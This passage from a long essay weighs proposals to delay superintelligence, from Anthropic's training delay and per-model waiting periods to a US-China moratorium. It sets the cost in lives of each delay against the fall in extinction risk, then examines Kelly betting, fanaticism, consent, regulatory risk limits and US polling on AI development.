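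Powerful AI may also be necessary for defence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects the most capable systems to be among the best protection against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If so, a country that kept to weaker tools would be safe only while everyone else did the same.

A ban would therefore have to work everywhere, and it would get harder to enforce over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years developers who obeyed a cap of 10²⁷ operations could achieve what would have taken about 10²⁹ at the start. To keep AI at the same level, governments would have to lower the cap to about 10²⁵, which many more organizations could reach. Aguirre accepts that the caps would mainly delay superintelligence.

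### Slowing down without stopping

Most proposals that drew attention in 2026 were for delays much shorter than a prohibition. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, so granting their request would not by itself postpone any benefits.

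Amodei went further in September, when he called for companies to slow down. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

In November Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company. The government could block a training run or release that was too dangerous. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. He still rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

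Anthropic had already begun to slow down on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

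The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can lose much of its lead to a delay that doesn't much change when superintelligence arrives.

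Waiting periods would do more to delay superintelligence, because they would apply to every new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would lose little time because they could keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse.

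Some critics think these delays are far too short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it negotiates with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85.

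Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They support building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A permanent limit of this kind would give up any benefits that only a more capable system could provide. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe a series of thresholds that companies could cross once they had proved their safeguards. Such thresholds would only postpone those benefits.

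### An agreement between the United States and China

Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause ends by default, whereas a moratorium lasts until people decide there is a good case for lifting it. He thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to one, because the danger will look less abstract as AI becomes more capable.

The main obstacle to a moratorium is checking that both sides comply. Ord suggests inspections, chips that report their location, and the destruction of equal numbers of chips on each side. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union once solved a similar problem with bombers by sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side could see them. He also thinks that people could come to see building superintelligence as wrong, as most now see human cloning. A moratorium could backfire, but it might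 become easier to maintain once investors stopped betting on superintelligence.

The benefits lost to a moratorium depend on when superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Ord's median date for AI able to take over the world and double the speed of science is 2038. If he is right, a moratorium that began in 2027 would sacrifice almost nothing in its first decade, provided it did not restrict weaker AI. If such AI could arrive in 2028, the losses would begin almost at once.

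### How much would each delay cost?

If superintelligence would have saved all of the 170,000 people who die each day, then each day of delay leads to 170,000 preventable deaths among people now alive. The table compares these deaths with the fall in extinction risk needed to offset them. The last column shows how far the risk would fall if it started at 20 per cent and dropped by a tenth each year.

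| Proposal | Delay to superintelligence | Deaths during the delay | Fall in risk needed (percentage points) | Fall in risk in the example (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | Up to 0.5 million | 0.006 | 0.01–0.02 |
| 14-day wait for each model | 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 60-day wait for each model | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 | 0.7 |
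| Amodei's "year or two" | 2 years | 124 million | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| A ten-year moratorium | 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 | 13 |
| Waiting for enhanced researchers | 25 years | 1.55 billion | 19 | 19 |

The number of deaths is an upper limit on the lives lost by waiting, because superintelligence couldn't prevent every death and specialized AI would prevent some of them anyway. Even with all of them counted, every delay of up to ten years is worthwhile in this example. Short delays lose few benefits but also achieve little, so the small loss is no reason to prefer them to longer ones. If safety research made no progress during the wait, none of the delays would be worthwhile for people now alive.

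### Sacks's criticism

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accepts that companies may slow down but objects to new rules. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks refused to suspend competition law so that they could "form a cartel", and thought liability for faulty products already gave them enough reason to be careful. Liability can discourage ordinary accidents, but nobody could enforce it after human extinction.

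In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. He argued that large companies can afford audits and evaluators but businesses that make small custom models can't. If he is right, the main loss would come from the rules rather than the delay, and much of it would affect the specialized systems that Aguirre hopes will replace superintelligence. Lawmakers could avoid most of that loss by exempting small and narrow models, as Aguirre proposes to do with liability. The exemption would need exceptions, since a small model trained to design viruses could be more dangerous than a large one that writes software.

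## May a few people take this gamble for everyone?

A positive expected gain probably doesn't by itself entitle a company to gamble with everyone's lives. Most of the mathematical objections to relying on expected value also count against refusing to build superintelligence, so they are weaker than they look. A stronger objection is that nobody has asked the people at risk for their consent. Regulators allow only far smaller risks from other industries, and most Americans oppose building superintelligence, at least until somebody can show that it is safe.

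### Betting everything

An average can rise while almost everyone loses. Suppose you have $1,000 and can bet on one coin flip a day, winning as much as you stake, and you guess right 75 per cent of the time. Each dollar you bet becomes $1.50 on average, so you would maximize expected value by betting everything every day. After five days you would have about $7,600 on average, but a 76 per cent chance of having nothing. After 50 days the average would be more than $600 billion, but the chance that you had any money left would be less than one in a million.

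The physicist John Kelly worked out in 1956 what fraction of your money to bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. For a bet like this one, which you win with probability p, the fraction is 2p − 1, which is half your money here. A win then multiplies your money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If you win three-quarters of the time, your money grows by about 14 per cent a day and reaches nearly $700,000 after 50 days.

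The blogger Scott Alexander applies this to technology in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He was replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued that campaigners against nuclear power thought they were saving the world but pushed it towards fossil fuels. Alexander agrees about nuclear power and calls technology in general a great bet, since society mostly recovered from mistakes such as leaded gasoline and thalidomide. But he thinks pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is "betting 100%". If people tried ten technologies like AI, each with an even chance of killing everyone, humanity would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten. Yet if each success tripled the value of the future, the ten gambles would multiply its expected value by about 58 (1.5¹⁰), so someone who cared only about expected value would take them all.

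A single launch fits this argument only partly. Gamblers keep some money back so that they can bet again, but a successful superintelligence might mean that humanity never has to take another such gamble. Refusing to launch can also mean betting everything repeatedly, because humanity would keep facing the other existential risks.

Kelly's rule also can't rank options that all carry some risk of extinction. Following it means maximizing the expected logarithm of your wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of losing everything rules out a bet. (Charles Jones's model avoids this by giving extinction a value of zero.) Alexander accepts that every technology has some risk of destroying the world, even vaccination when people first tried it, and that never trying to build AI would be "pretty depressing".

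The useful part of Kelly's advice is to keep the stakes small. Companies can follow it by testing weak systems before they build stronger ones, but launching a system that nobody could stop would go against it.

### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always favours giving up a guaranteed benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Maximizing expected value is fanatical unless there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be. If a good future with superintelligence is worth a million times as much as the ordinary one, the formula 1 − B/G implies that people should accept up to a 99.9999 per cent risk of extinction to launch it. Anyone who wants a launch can therefore justify it by assuming a large enough prize.

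The same reasoning can rule out almost any action. Alexander made up a figure of one in 100 billion for the risk that the first vaccination would kill everyone. If extinction would prevent the 10²³ lives in Bostrom's estimate for our supercluster, the expected loss from that vaccination was a trillion lives, far more than vaccines have saved. But vaccination also makes it slightly less likely that a disease will end humanity, and nobody knows which of these two tiny probabilities is larger.

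If many people each ignore a very small risk, the combined risk can be large. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any probability below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. If 10,000 laboratories each ran an experiment with a 1-in-20,000 chance of ending the world, each could ignore its own risk under Buffon's rule, but together they would have a 39 per cent chance of ending the world.

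Another remedy is to put an upper limit on value, as Jones's model does when γ is above 1. But the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory that avoids fanaticism has a drawback. It must either let people turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or let them prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

Fanaticism is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on galaxies full of people, but it doesn't justify dismissing the risk from AI, because many researchers estimate that risk at 5 or 10 per cent, which isn't tiny.

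### When nobody knows the odds

Since experts disagree widely about the risk, some people would prefer a rule that doesn't need probabilities. One such rule, maximin, chooses the option with the best worst case, but it doesn't help here because extinction is possible with or without superintelligence.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower use of maximin in 2006. He thought it made sense when people have no reliable probabilities, some options could lead to unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees. A healthy 20-year-old with a good life might meet the last condition, but a dying patient wouldn't, because refusing superintelligence guarantees that patient almost nothing.

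Many environmental laws follow some version of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a dangerous technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong version would forbid every option, because doing nothing is dangerous too. For example, Alexander thinks building many more nuclear power plants might have led to one or two more accidents like Chernobyl, but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution.

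The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that leaders may sometimes risk everything their people have in order to avert a terrible evil, but not to gain a great good. He also argued that nobody may ever stake the existence of humanity. His distinction is a plausible reason to give more weight to the protection superintelligence might offer against other threats than to the wealth it might bring. But his absolute ban doesn't help us choose if humanity's existence is at stake with or without superintelligence.

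A more practical rule is to compare the options using the most pessimistic probabilities that seem reasonable. Suppose the ordinary future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. The risk of extinction could be as high as 10 per cent without superintelligence and 50 per cent if it is launched. Refusing then has an expected value of at least 90. Launching has an expected value of at least 62.5 if a good future with superintelligence is worth 125, but at least 500 if it is worth 1,000. So even this cautious rule can favour the gamble if that future is valuable enough.

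### Does everyone have to agree?

A surgeon who operates on patients against their will acts wrongly, even if the operation is likely to help them. By the same reasoning, it is wrong for a company to expose eight billion people to a risk of death without their agreement, however large the expected benefit.

Imposing a risk can't require the consent of everyone exposed to it, because that rule would forbid driving and flying, which impose small risks on people who never accepted them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving arguably passes this test, since nearly everyone who could be hit by a truck also depends on the goods that trucks carry. Superintelligence could pass only if people were assured of a share in its benefits, and no company can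 guarantee that by itself.

Supporters of an early launch reply that people haven't consented to waiting either. Up to 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, while a launch with a 10 per cent risk of extinction has an expected death toll of about 820 million. If only the number of deaths matters, the two options are not very different.

Many philosophers would treat the two groups of deaths differently, because the company would cause the first and only allow the second. In 1967 Philippa Foot argued that a doctor with a small supply of a drug may use it to save five patients instead of one who needs all of it, but may not kill someone to make medicine for the five from the body. If Foot is right, a company can't justify causing deaths merely by showing that it would prevent a similar number.

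This distinction better supports a company's decision not to launch than a government's decision to stop others from launching. A government that stops sick people from taking a cure is doing something to them, not just letting them die. But this cure might also kill people who never asked for it, which is a normal reason for a government to step in.

A company might also say that a careless rival is about to launch, so going first would lower the overall risk. That could be true, but every company in a race can say the same about the others.

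### How much risk do regulators accept?

Under the safety goals of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the chance that a reactor accident will quickly kill an average person living nearby should be no more than 0.1 per cent of that person's risk of dying in other accidents, or about one in 2 million a year. NRC (2000) also mentions that the agency's advisers had recommended a goal of one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. That limit is looser because core damage need not kill anyone. For example, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths.

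Aviation regulators aimed for less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they assumed that about 100 kinds of failure could each cause a fatal accident, so they allowed each kind at most once in a billion hours. Under American rules, such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration defines in *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) as not expected during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. The rule reproduced by CustomsMobile also requires that no single failure be enough to cause a catastrophe.

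| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reactor accident quickly kills a given neighbour (NRC limit) | 1 in 2 million a year |
| Damage to a reactor's core (goal recommended to the NRC) | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| One type of catastrophic aircraft failure (limit) | 1 in a billion per flying hour |
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment (median of AI researchers, 2023) | 1 in 20 |

A 5 per cent chance of death equals the risk of living for 100,000 years beside a reactor at the NRC's risk limit. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Averaged over the decade, that annual risk is about 20,000 times the nuclear limit.

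Regulators set these limits for technologies with much smaller benefits. The NRC also wants reactors to be about as safe as other ways of generating electricity, or safer, but there may be no other way to get some of the benefits superintelligence could offer. Doctors accept far higher risks when the benefit is large. A bone marrow transplant from a donor can kill a tenth of patients, but they usually have a deadly disease and have agreed to the treatment.

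Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of risk, estimated in 1969 that people accept about 1,000 times more risk when they choose it than when others impose it on them. Even 1,000 times the nuclear limit is only a one-in-2,000 risk per year. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Starr's work to argue that society has to decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit, and finds little discussion of this in AI policy. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly argues that engineers and companies can't choose acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI by themselves, and that no major jurisdiction has set any yet.

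The builders of the atomic bomb may have set their own limit on the risk. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Nobody asked the public what risk it would accept. Such a limit is only useful if the risk is calculated correctly, and Nielsen recalls that physicists were right that a hydrogen bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, but expected 6 megatons from a 1954 test that produced 15.

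Aviation also has an advantage over AI, because passengers can refuse to fly with an airline they don't trust. Nielsen reports that deaths per airline passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. He thinks markets provide safety well when customers quickly suffer the harm, but badly when the harm falls on other people.

### What does the public want?

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement made public support a condition for building superintelligence. At about the same time, the Institute commissioned a survey from Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Only 16 per cent of respondents wanted companies to develop it under current conditions, and 64 per cent did not. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon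 and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the 64 per cent included 30 per cent who would never allow it and 34 per cent who would wait until somebody had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.

Three American surveys from 2026 also found that most people were cautious: the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a newer Bryson Gillette survey described by Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

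| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% oppose |
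| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | What should US companies do about the pace of AI? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In AI Policy Institute polling, people preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 per cent. Similarly, in September 2026 Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported strong support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

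Of these surveys, only the 2025 one asked people to rate the possible benefits and risks of superhuman AI side by side. About 67 per cent thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 58 per cent said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. But 66 per cent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to, so many people evidently found both sides persuasive. For AI that only matched human experts, 83 per cent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, which suggests that many people want cures more than superintelligence or an end to death.

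None of the published results shows what chance of extinction people would accept for a particular benefit. Someone who wants proof of safety might accept a risk of one in a hundred or insist on one in a billion. A more useful survey would ask whether people would accept a 1, 5 or 10 per cent chance that everyone dies in exchange for, for example, 20 more years of healthy life.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the percentages may be too high. Quinnipiac doesn't campaign for one, however, and 86 per cent of its respondents wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. A larger problem is that all these surveys were done in the United States, which has only about 4 per cent of the world's people, so even overwhelming support there wouldn't amount to consent from everyone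 else.

### Whose values should decide?

Cremer and Kemp worry that a small group of researchers with unusual values has too much influence over which risks humanity takes. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Transhumanists, who see value in moving beyond human biology, are also unusual. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 members who replied were men. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of the money.

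These values can affect which gambles look reasonable. Bostrom considers permanent technological stagnation an existential catastrophe, even if people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years. Someone who agrees has a reason most people would not share to risk a great deal for superintelligence.

One answer is that these scholars are only exploring ideas. Cremer and Kemp reply that the scholars have real influence, since a report by the UN Secretary-General has discussed existential risk and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, cited Toby Ord.

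Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular theory can be correct, but they think relying on one contested theory is dangerous when nobody knows which theory is right. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best, and to let a much wider range of people help decide which risks are worth taking.

A better answer is that people don't need unusual values to want to prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument relies only on what people alive today would pay for their own safety. Cremer and Kemp's criticism therefore weakens the case for gambling on a vast future much more than it weakens the case for caution.

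Asking the public wouldn't settle every question about values, because answers can change with how a question is framed. In 2019 the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that most people didn't think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left some survivors. Most did think so when told to assume that the future would otherwise be extremely good. People who haven't been born also can't answer surveys or join a citizens' assembly. But an assembly would represent far more of the people at risk than the boards of a few AI companies do.
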